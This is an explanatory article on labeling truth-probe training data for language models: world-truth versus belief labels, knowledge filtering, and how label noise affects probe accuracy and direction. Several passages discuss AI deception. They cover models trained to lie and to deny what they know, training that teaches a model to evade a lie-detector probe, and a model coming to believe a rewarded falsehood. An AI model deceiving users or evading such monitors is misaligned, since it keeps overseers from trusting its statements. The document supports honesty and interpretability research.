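# Labeling truth probe data by world truth or by what the model knows

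## What truth probes are and two ways to label their training data

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a statement, and predicts whether the statement is true. Researchers build these probes because language models write falsehoods so fluently and confidently that readers often can't tell from the text which sentences to distrust. Sometimes the model lacks the relevant fact, but sometimes it has the fact and writes something else anyway, which a probe might catch. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the goal as a technique for determining whether a given model believes a given statement. In this literature, "know" and "believe" are shorthand for information that a model has stored from its training and can apply to a sentence.

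A truth probe is trained on statements labeled true or false. Researchers usually label each statement by whether it is true in the world, which they check against a source such as a map, dictionary or database. But the model may never have encountered the fact in training, or may have learned a wrong version of it. Researchers can train the probe on all the factually labeled statements, or only on those the model demonstrably knows. This choice affects what the probe detects and what its accuracy means.

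### Training and testing a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A sentence of ten tokens therefore produces 320 vectors.

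In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a typical method. They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France.", half true and half false, and ran each one through the model. For each statement, they kept only the vector at the closing full stop from one chosen layer and paired it with the statement's label. They fitted a probe to 1,116 of these pairs and tested it on the other 478. They then repeated this for every layer.

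The full stop is a sensible place to read because these models process text from left to right, so only a late token can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark also had more direct evidence. They gave Llama 2 13B a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. Then, one token and one layer at a time, they replaced a vector with the corresponding vector from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the vectors at the end of the statement, including its full stop, pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE", which suggests that the model represents something like the statement's truth value there. The last word was a worse place to read because vectors there sometimes clustered by word, so sentences ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*,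 object to relying on any one fixed position and score every token instead, though they note that most probes read only the last.

Fitting a linear probe means finding a direction $w$ in the space of activations along which true statements lie further than false ones. The simplest method subtracts one average from another. In the form that Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use for a related task, the mean-difference probe is

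$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activation to classify, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the average activations of the two classes, and $\mu$ is the midpoint between them. A positive score puts the statement on the true side. The logistic probe of Poulis and colleagues turns the position along $w$ into a probability:

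$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w^\top (h - \bar{h})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average over all training activations, and an optimiser adjusts $w$ in small steps until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The two methods can find different directions. If another feature, such as sentence topic, partly overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts $w$ to avoid the interference, while the difference of averages does not. In the mean-difference formula, the labels only determine which average includes each statement, so a wrongly labeled statement pulls the wrong average towards its own activation.

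With 4,096 adjustable weights and 1,116 examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of its training set, including a random one. Its training score therefore means little, so researchers test it on held-out statements. They report the results in two main ways. Accuracy is the share of test statements that the probe puts on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and two false ones 0.85 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because both true statements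 rank above both false ones.

A milder case of this occurred in Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, one of the earliest truth-probe studies. On 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7b wrote, their classifier was only 56% to 64% accurate, depending on the layer, although its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76. It labeled about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. After they used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold, accuracy on the rest was 65% to 71%.

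A probe can score well on held-out statements of the kind it was trained on and still fail on other kinds. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe for plain city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but when they applied it to negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."), its AUROC between layers 4 and 10 was close to 0, meaning it ranked true and false statements almost exactly backwards. The problem was gone by the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested a feature that would behave this way, the strength of the association between two names. "Paris" is associated with "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not".

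So a serious test includes other sentence forms and topics. It also helps to check how well a classifier can do from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports such a check for Marks and Tegmark's probes. A classifier that saw only the words, trained on statements comparing two numbers and tested on statements translating Spanish words, got 49% right. The published probes on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models got 97%, so wording cannot account for that transfer.

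All of these figures measure how well the probe matches the labels in the test set. If the labels come from a map, a high score means the probe agrees with the map.

### World labels and belief labels

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo" to show how labeling can go wrong. The sentence is false, since Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. "False" is its world label, which comes from an outside source regardless of what the model knows. A belief label comes from the model's own answer or verdict, so the sentence has no belief label for a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau.

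One way to get a belief label is to ask the model. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) did this for a spam probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They hold that a probe should detect a property of the model, not factual accuracy. They asked the model whether each email was spam, compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and kept only the emails where the higher-scoring word matched the dataset's label. This is knowledge filtering, which removes examples that fail a test of the model's knowledge. The world label and belief label agree on all the remaining examples, so the two labelings differ only on the removed ones.

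What it removes is of two sorts, and a definition from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad helps to keep them apart. Write $K$ for the information stored in a model. A statement $\phi$ counts as true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$, as false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \geq \xi$, and as neither if both probabilities fall short, where $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are thresholds. Setting that verdict beside the world label gives three groups. A known statement is one whose truth value the model gets right. A misbelieved statement is one on which the model consistently holds the wrong truth value. An unknown statement is one on which the model has no usable information either way. For an imaginary model, three statements about cities might fall out like this:

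| Statement | World label | Belief label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | true | known |
| The city of Bissau is in Congo. | false | none | unknown |
| Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago. | false | true | misbelieved |

The Obama example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Obama was born in Honolulu, but so much text mentions him together with Chicago that a model can complete the sentence with "Chicago" by association. Which group a statement belongs to depends on the model as well as the statement. A model that has read about Guinea-Bissau will know that the Bissau sentence is false, so this false statement counts as known for that model.

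The line between what a model knows and doesn't know isn't sharp, so "known" always means known on some stated test. A model with no record of Bissau could still give Congo a low probability because any single country is unlikely to be right, and with a lenient threshold that counts as "false". A forced choice between "Yes" and "No" has the same weakness, since one word nearly always scores at least slightly higher. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids a sharp line by treating knowledge as a matter of degree. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every plausible wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

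Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented places to write statements they could be sure were unknown to any model. Their dataset has 2,750 affirmative statements about real cities and 876 about invented ones, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". These places don't exist in reality or in fiction, so no model can have learned where they are. It is less certain whether a model processes an invented name in the same way as a real but obscure one, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say these stand-ins need further validation.

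Early probes used only world labels. Azaria and Mitchell built most of their 6,084 statements from tables. A true statement about an element used a value from that element's row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one used a value from another row. For general science, they had ChatGPT write facts and their opposites, and discarded 48 that either of two human annotators questioned. They wanted the statements to rely on information in the model's training data, but they describe no test of whether the model had learned it. Their classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, scored 81% on cities and 62% on chemical elements at its best layer in OPT-6.7b. They guessed that the model's training data contained more about cities. If so, part of the gap reflects what the model had learned rather than how well the classifier reads it, and world labels alone cannot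 separate the two. Marks and Tegmark also used world labels, but chose statements simple enough that their models very likely knew them.

### Given statements and the model's own answers

The term "truth probe" covers two easily confused settings. The probe may judge a statement that a researcher wrote and the model only reads, or it may judge the model's own answer to a question. Poulis and colleagues call these settings input-truth and output-truth, and study the first. Facts the model doesn't know have different effects in the two settings.

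A researcher who builds a balanced dataset of given statements makes half the statements about obscure cities true and half false. The model has no information to distinguish them, so a probe that reads only the model's knowledge will get about half of them right. A probe with two outputs still has to label each one true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented entities as true or false, even after they had added a way for the probes to abstain.

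If the model writes the answers instead, its lack of knowledge predicts the label. When asked where an obscure person was born, it will usually name a city, and the guess will usually be wrong because there are so many cities to choose from. A probe can therefore score well by detecting that the model does not recognise the person, without detecting whether the answer is true.

Cheang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual prompts, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the 8,787 errors, they blocked information from flowing from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as associated, like Obama and Chicago, if the block changed the model's output more than it did for the average right answer. The other 7,381 errors (84%) depended little on the subject. Probes separated these unassociated errors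 from right answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For the associated errors, the same kinds of probe had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69.

These categories are similar to unknown and misbelieved, but not the same. The sorting depends on how the model produced one answer, not on whether it gives that answer consistently, and because the threshold is an average, some correct answers must also fall below it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly divides model errors into "wrong knowledge" and "knowledge deficit". Even with these imprecisions, the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 is large, and a single AUROC for the mixture would hide it.

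Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probe the model before it answers. They read the activation at the end of a question, such as which country the English town of Hungerford is in, and predict whether the model will answer correctly. On questions about cities, a mean-difference probe fitted to general trivia scored 5 to 18 AUROC points higher than the best method that did not use activations. Since there is no true or false answer yet, the probe must be reading something closer to whether the model is equipped to answer. In models that sometimes reply "I don't know", that reply correlated strongly with the probe's score.

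Gekhman and colleagues removed this shortcut with a method they call knowledge-aware probing. They wanted a probe that could tell right from wrong answers to the same question, so they trained it mostly on questions the model seemed to know. When the model's most likely answer was correct, they used it as the positive example. They then sampled more answers to the same question until they got a wrong one, which they used as the negative example. Both examples concern a subject the model recognises, so the probe can't separate them by recognition alone.

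## Deciding whether the probe should report truth or the model's belief

Suppose a language model has stored the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, and repeats it in an answer. A probe for truth should classify the sentence as false, while a probe for the model's belief should classify it as true. The right label therefore depends on what the probe is for.

### Catching errors, detecting lies and reading hidden knowledge

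A probe that warns users about factual errors has to classify the Obama sentence as false, because a user who repeats it is wrong whether or not the model believed it. World labels are therefore right for both training and testing. There is no reason to remove statements the model doesn't know, since ignorance causes so many errors. A probe that catches these errors only by detecting an unfamiliar name is still useful here. But a probe can't add facts the model lacks, and if a false belief and a true one look alike in the activations, correct labels won't help separate them.

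A lie detector should not flag the Obama sentence. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a common definition under which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. World labels alone can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. On their benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

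Researchers usually get belief labels for lie detection by knowledge filtering. Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then had it answer each one twice, once under instructions that encouraged honesty and once under instructions that encouraged lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts labeled by a similar rule, in which a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. For statements the model knows, the answer key also shows what the model believes, so labeling takes little work.

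The filter leaves out the case where a model believes the answer is Chicago but says "Honolulu" in order to mislead. Its answer is true, so it isn't a lie under the definition above. It is a lie under a looser definition that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses, which only requires the model to state something it believes to be false. An auditor looking for attempts to mislead would want to catch this case, and only a belief label marks it. Both labels miss some other deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, so a truth probe has no falsehood to detect.

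Eliciting latent knowledge means getting at information that a model holds but doesn't report, including answers that people can't check. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers a readout of this kind as one signal within an audit, and also shows that training can teach a model to evade it. For this purpose, the probe should report what the model knows, so the natural training set is statements the model knows. But people want to use the probe where they have no answer key, so they can't confirm that it still follows the model's knowledge rather than, say, what a human labeler would have guessed.

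### Whose labels the probe fits

World labels are convenient because anyone can look them up, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that using them to read a model's beliefs builds in a bias. Their argument relies on their threshold definitions of true, false and neither, which depend on the model's stored information and not on the world. With both thresholds at 0.8, a statement to which the model gives a probability of 0.6 is neither, even if a map shows whether it is true.

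Applying these definitions to a whole dataset gives one distribution of labels, $G_{\mathcal{M}}$. Labeling the data from maps and dictionaries gives another, $G_{\mathcal{D}}$. Researchers train the probe only on $G_{\mathcal{D}}$, and they can't simply look up $G_{\mathcal{M}}$ because they often don't know what text the model learned from. According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, existing methods treat the two distributions as equal. Where the distributions differ, the fitted probe partly reflects how people labeled the data.

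Suppose a model believes 100 famous quotations are genuine, but 70 are misattributed. A probe fitted to world labels would do better by calling them all false than by calling them all true. If statements about quotations share a direction in the activations, a linear probe can do this by putting a negative weight on that direction. It would then be right about 70 quotations but misreport the model's belief about all 100.

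Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make the same point with the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The forecaster can predict prices well by reversing whatever the uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks.

The size of the bias depends on how many world-truth labels disagree with the model's beliefs, so it should be small for a model that knows nearly every statement in the dataset. The bias is also not a problem for an error detector, which should report the opposite of a belief that is reliably wrong.

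The probe's scores have a similar problem. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is undecided or that the probe can't read its state, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that an uncalibrated probe can't distinguish the two. At best, a logistic probe fitted to world labels estimates how often statements with similar activations are true, not how confident the model is in them.

### Properties that coincide with truth

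Training only on known statements makes the two labelings agree, but it doesn't answer another of Levinstein and Herrmann's objections. A training set needs statements that the model is in a position to know and that people can label without dispute. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". For the statements that remain, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these would score about as well as a probe for truth.

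Doubtful labels can even favor a probe for the wrong property. One sentence in a dataset that Levinstein and Herrmann used says that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If its label is "true", a probe for common belief fits it better than a probe for truth. The worry has empirical support, since their probes' accuracy fell from 81–83% on scientific facts to 37–41% on negated ones. It matters most for latent knowledge, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" is harmless on trivia but fails on anything the model knows and most people don't.

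Researchers can also try to do without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, pairs each statement with its negation. It fits a probe whose outputs for the pair, $p^+$ and $p^-$, make this quantity small:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one towards 0, which keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on simple statements in LLaMA 30B, the probes made both terms small but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Most had just detected which sentence contained the negation.

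Better data might fix that particular failure, but consistency can't single out truth even in principle. For a statement $x$ and any property $P$ of it,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", the first probability is that $x$ is true and commonly believed, and the second is that $x$ is false or not commonly believed. The two probabilities add up to 1, just as the probabilities of "true" and "false" do.

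### What would justify calling the output a belief

A high score against either kind of label is therefore not enough to show that a probe has found a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a representation can meet to varying degrees. These include accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Accuracy requires the probe to be right on subjects where the model should know the answer. Coherence requires the probe's outputs to be consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the activations to work across subjects.

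The remaining criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing the activations. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, an experimenter shifts the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model was using that representation, it should then give worse advice about whether a $50 or a $75 record player is cheaper. The forecasts in the stock example fail this criterion because the uncle never acts on them.

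The accuracy criterion gives knowledge filtering a philosophical basis. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with obvious facts, such as whether it is raining, and assumes the speaker gets them right. Only then can the listener work out where the speaker is mistaken. Similarly, world labels on obvious facts can give a belief probe its starting point, but they can't be its only test. If a model believes the Obama sentence, a working belief probe has to classify it as true, and a test with world labels would count that as an error.

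However, Levinstein and Herrmann warn that filtering the data down to statements the model is likely to know might give the probe little feedback on what the model's uncertain states look like. They suggest describing games of chance to the model. For example, after a prompt about drawing a ball at random from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, "The ball drawn is purple" gets the label 0.4. The researcher knows the right degree of confidence because the prompt gives the odds.

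Some models now do fairly well on these criteria. Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) found strong accuracy in large models and showed that changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed behavior. Coherence was moderate. Training on diverse data gave directions that worked across subjects.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that meeting the criteria is enough. A model might merely accept a statement, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Like belief, acceptance guides behavior and has to be fairly coherent, so a probe could give the same results for both. But acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, so they want tests of behavior in many settings. This matters for lie detection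 because a model could sincerely accept a claim for one task without believing it.

### The case for world labels

Researchers can't look up what a model believes, and asking it isn't enough, because a model that lies about a fact may also lie about whether it believes that fact. Smith and colleagues think there may sometimes be no determinate answer to what a current model believes. They also show that a prompt meant to make a model lie can appear to change its belief instead, which would make the false answer honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what, if anything, the model takes to be true.

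Cooney and colleagues also point out that showing a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so test sets can contain only lies that some method can catch. Establishing even one belief can take a lot of work. They trained models to treat the user as female, or as male, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They then tested the models on tasks where gender mattered indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models followed the trained gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on a newer one. This is good evidence that the models hold the belief in general, but weaker evidence about any single answer. When they surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, they found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were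 supposedly lying about.

World labels avoid these problems. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) recommends holding AI systems to truthfulness (saying only what is true) before honesty (saying only what they believe), partly because checking a statement against the world requires no theory of machine belief. The paper also describes a loophole in honesty. If training rewards a useful falsehood and an honesty check penalizes only lies, the model may come to believe the falsehood, and even a perfect belief probe would not flag it.

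World labels can be wrong too. Evans and colleagues accept that any procedure for deciding what is true will make errors. They propose starting with negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems at the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false.

Cooney and colleagues give another argument against insisting on belief. The aim is to prevent harmful behavior whatever the model believes, so a detector that picks up something merely correlated with lying can still help. But they also give the reply that a single harmful act may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal suggests that it will try again. A user who received a wrong answer only needs to know whether it was true, while a developer deciding whether to keep the model in service also needs to know whether the model believed it.

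| Purpose | Training label | Test label |
|---|---|---|
| Catch factual errors | World label on known, unknown and misbelieved statements | World label on the mix of statements that users will meet |
| Detect lies | Belief label, in practice usually the world label on known statements | Belief label, with misbelieved statements included |
| Elicit latent knowledge | World label on known statements | World label on checkable facts that the model knows but does not report |

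## Calculating how much label noise unknown and misbelieved facts add

Label noise is disagreement between a label and the property the probe should detect. World labels are correct about the world, so they are noisy only when used in place of belief labels. The amount of noise depends on how many statements the model doesn't know or has wrong, and we can calculate it with simple algebra.

### The best score a belief probe can get

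Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the statements in a dataset, misbelieves a share $m$, and has no usable information about the remaining share $u$, so that $k + m + u = 1$. Suppose also that each of these three groups contains as many true statements as false ones. Researchers have to estimate the shares by testing the model. The running example uses $k = 0.7$, $m = 0.1$ and $u = 0.2$.

Now imagine a probe that reads the model's beliefs without error. It gives a high score to every statement the model believes, a low score to every statement the model disbelieves, and a middling score to every unknown one. Against world labels, this probe gets all the known statements right and all the misbelieved ones wrong. On the unknown ones it can only guess, so it gets half of them right:

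$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{u}{2} = 0.80$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with a tie counting as half. The table gives the credit for each combination of true and false statements.

| | False and known (low score) | False and misbelieved (high score) | False and unknown (middling score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and known (high score) | 1 | ½ | 1 |
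| True and misbelieved (low score) | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| True and unknown (middling score) | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Multiplying each entry by the shares of its row and column, and adding up, gives

$$\text{AUROC} = k^2 + 2ku + km + \frac{u^2}{2} = 0.49 + 0.28 + 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.86$$

So a flawless belief probe appears to be wrong on about a fifth of the statements, entirely because of the labels. As long as $k$ is larger than $m$, no ranking based on belief alone can score higher than 0.86. If a probe scored 0.92 on a large test set with these shares, either it would be using something besides the model's beliefs or the estimated shares would be wrong.

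Ignorance and false belief don't cost the same. In accuracy, a misbelieved statement costs twice as much as an unknown one. In AUROC the difference is much bigger. Because the shares add up to 1, the shortfall simplifies to

$$1 - \text{AUROC} = m + um + \frac{u^2}{2}$$

The perfect probe loses 0.02 when 20% of statements are unknown and none are misbelieved. It loses five times as much, 0.10, when 10% are misbelieved and none are unknown.

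The 0.86 does rely on unknown statements getting middling scores, and ordinary two-way probes often classify such statements confidently. If the probe scatters them at random between high and low, its AUROC drops to 0.80, the same as its accuracy. A general result gives the same number. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, consider a dataset where a share $\alpha$ of the examples labeled positive are really negative, and a share $\beta$ of those labeled negative are really positive. If the mislabeled examples are otherwise typical of their real class, then for any classifier

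$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

If the confident guesses count as beliefs, the world labels disagree with the model's beliefs on a fraction $m + u/2 = 0.2$ of the statements in each class. A probe that scores perfectly against belief labels then scores $0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 = 0.80$ against world labels, and one that scores 0.90 against belief labels scores 0.74.

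The formula is linear and increasing, so a probe that ranks statements better by belief also scores higher against the noisy labels. Researchers can therefore use a world-labeled test set to choose between two belief probes, even though neither probe's score is accurate. This only works if the wrong labels are random. If they correlate with some feature of the statements, a probe that detects that feature can score higher without being better at detecting belief.

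### How the labels change the probe's direction

Noise in the test labels distorts a probe's score, while noise in the training labels changes the probe itself. The effect of training noise is easy to see in the mean-difference probe, because its direction is one average minus another.

Let $\mu_B$ be the average activation of statements the model believes and $\mu_D$ the average of those it disbelieves. A belief probe should point along $\Delta = \mu_B - \mu_D$. Assume that average activations depend on what the model believes and not on whether it is right, so falsehoods it believes have the same average activation as truths it believes. For unknown statements, let $\nu_T$ be the average activation of the true ones and $\nu_F$ the average of the false ones, and let $\delta = \nu_T - \nu_F$.

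World labels sort these groups into two classes. The "true" class contains known truths, which the model believes, and misbelieved truths, which it disbelieves, along with the unknown truths. In the "false" class the roles are reversed:

$$\mu_{\text{true}} = k\mu_B + m\mu_D + u\nu_T, \qquad \mu_{\text{false}} = k\mu_D + m\mu_B + u\nu_F$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the probe's direction:

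$$w = (k - m)\Delta + u\delta$$

In the running example this is $0.6\Delta + 0.2\delta$.

Suppose first that true and false unknown statements look the same on average, so $\delta = 0$. The direction is then 60% as long as it would be with clean labels, but it points the same way, so the probe ranks statements the same. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves the general result: if every label has the same chance $\rho$ of being wrong, the noise multiplies the mean-difference direction by $1 - 2\rho$. Here $\rho = m + u/2$, which makes the factor $k - m$. The direction therefore reverses only if misbelieved statements outnumber known ones.

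The threshold is more vulnerable to unknown statements than the direction is. The mean-difference probe puts its threshold at the midpoint between the two class averages, and unknown statements count towards both. If their activations lie to one side of the midpoint between $\mu_B$ and $\mu_D$, they shift the threshold towards that side. This can lower accuracy without changing AUROC.

If $\delta$ is not zero, the direction tilts. This can happen with statements about obscure cities. Large countries contain more cities, so the true statements will often name a large country. If the dataset's author picks the countries for the false statements evenly from a list, the false statements will name small countries more often. Then $\delta$ will point towards "names a large country", even if the model has no information about where any of these cities are.

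If $\delta$ is as long as $\Delta$ and perpendicular to it, the probe in the running example tilts 18° away from the belief direction. For a weaker model with $k = 0.4$, $m = 0.1$ and $u = 0.5$, it tilts 59°, and the size of the country then affects the probe's output more than the model's belief does. Collecting more statements of the same kind doesn't help, because the estimate converges to the tilted direction. An error detector may benefit from the tilt, since statements about large countries are more likely to be true, but only if it is used on statements from a similar dataset.

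Things get worse if the unknown statements are not evenly split between the classes. Suppose they make up a share $u_T$ of the true class and $u_F$ of the false class, all with the same average activation $\nu$, and that the model misbelieves nothing. Then

$$w = \left(1 - \frac{u_T + u_F}{2}\right)\Delta + (u_T - u_F)(\nu - c)$$

where $c$ is the midpoint between $\mu_B$ and $\mu_D$. The extra term points between familiar and unfamiliar statements. It is large when a probe judges a model's own answers, because most wrong answers are about things the model doesn't know.

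Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) create this kind of imbalance on purpose in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to separate true statements from everything else, including statements about invented places and about well-known fictional ones such as Bikini Bottom. They then relabeled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many ordinary true statements it no longer classified as true. Across 21 models and three subjects, relabeling the unfamiliar invented statements generally caused more of these errors than relabeling the fictional ones, though the difference was clearer when they made the same changes in a prompt instead of a probe. Labeling by world truth is a milder change, since it labels only some of the unknown statements true. Still, the experiment shows that the labels on statements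 a model knows nothing about can affect how a probe classifies statements the model does know.

### Whether filtering makes up for the lost data

Knowledge filtering removes the noise, but it also removes statements, and a probe trained on fewer statements has a larger random error. Suppose there are $n$ statements, and the activations in each class scatter around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$ in any given direction. The difference between two averages of $n/2$ activations then has a random error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in that direction. With $\delta = 0$, dividing the length of the signal by this error gives

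$$\text{all statements: } \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\,(k - m)\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{known statements only: } \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\sqrt{kn}$$

Only $k - m$ and $\sqrt{k}$ differ between the two. Squaring them converts the comparison into numbers of clean statements:

| Shares | Signal from all statements ($k - m$) | Signal from known statements ($\sqrt{k}$) | What 1,000 statements are worth unfiltered | What is left after filtering |
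|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.95$, $m = 0.01$, $u = 0.04$ | 0.94 | 0.97 | 884 clean statements | 950 |
| $k = 0.7$, $m = 0.1$, $u = 0.2$ | 0.60 | 0.84 | 360 clean statements | 700 |
| $k = 0.4$, $m = 0.1$, $u = 0.5$ | 0.30 | 0.63 | 90 clean statements | 400 |

For a strong model and easy facts, the gain from filtering hardly justifies testing every statement. In the running example, a researcher who doesn't filter needs about 1,940 statements to match 1,000 that go through the filter. If statements are plentiful, using the extra ones may still take less work than testing.

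In this calculation filtering never does worse than not filtering, because $(k-m)^2$ can't be larger than $k$, so the assumptions need checking. The calculation assumes that activations scatter by the same amount in the filtered and unfiltered data. But each unfiltered class mixes believed and disbelieved statements, which adds some scatter along $\Delta$, and accounting for this would favor filtering slightly more. The calculation also assumes that known statements have the same $\Delta$ as the statements on which people will use the probe. If known facts are mostly famous ones, a direction fitted to them may be precise and still not work on those statements.

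The other big assumption is that the filter makes no errors. Wrongly discarding known statements is fairly harmless. In the running example, the signal is still 0.75 if the filter discards a fifth of them. The filter can also let in unknown statements. If it tests each statement with a single yes-or-no question, the model guesses right on about half of the unknown ones, so one in eight of the statements kept is a lucky guess. The signal is then 0.78, still well above 0.60.

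But such a filter can also introduce a bias. Suppose the model answers "yes" to an unfamiliar statement if it sounds plausible and "no" otherwise. The true statements that pass will then sound plausible and the false ones that pass will sound implausible, even if plausibility and truth were unrelated among the unknown statements in the original dataset. A lenient filter can therefore replace random noise, which a mean-difference probe tolerates, with a systematic difference that it doesn't tolerate.

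### When label noise is harmless

Research on noisy labels is much older than truth probes, and it is fairly reassuring about random errors. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, study noise that depends only on the class. A positive example gets the wrong label with probability $\rho_+$ and a negative one with probability $\rho_-$. If $p$ is the chance that an example is really positive, the chance that its label says so is

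$$\tilde{p} = (1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)\,p + \rho_-$$

When the two error rates are equal, $\tilde{p}$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. When they differ, the ranking stays the same but the threshold has to move away from one half. If $\rho_+ = 0.3$ and $\rho_- = 0.1$, the right cutoff for $\tilde{p}$ is 0.4. A truth dataset would have error rates that differ in this direction if the model disbelieved true statements more often than it believed false ones.

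Natarajan and colleagues prove that logistic regression can handle this noise if it weights mistakes on the two classes differently. They also give a corrected version of the training loss. If $\ell(t, y)$ is the penalty for giving score $t$ to an example with label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, the corrected penalty is

$$\tilde{\ell}(t, y) = \frac{(1 - \rho_{-y})\,\ell(t, y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t, -y)}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}$$

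Averaged over the random errors in the labels, this corrected loss equals the penalty for the clean label. But its denominator shrinks as the noise increases, which magnifies random error. On artificial data that a line could separate perfectly, the corrected loss gave 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped. On the Heart benchmark, which has only 270 examples, it gave 83% with 20% flipped and 57% with 40% flipped.

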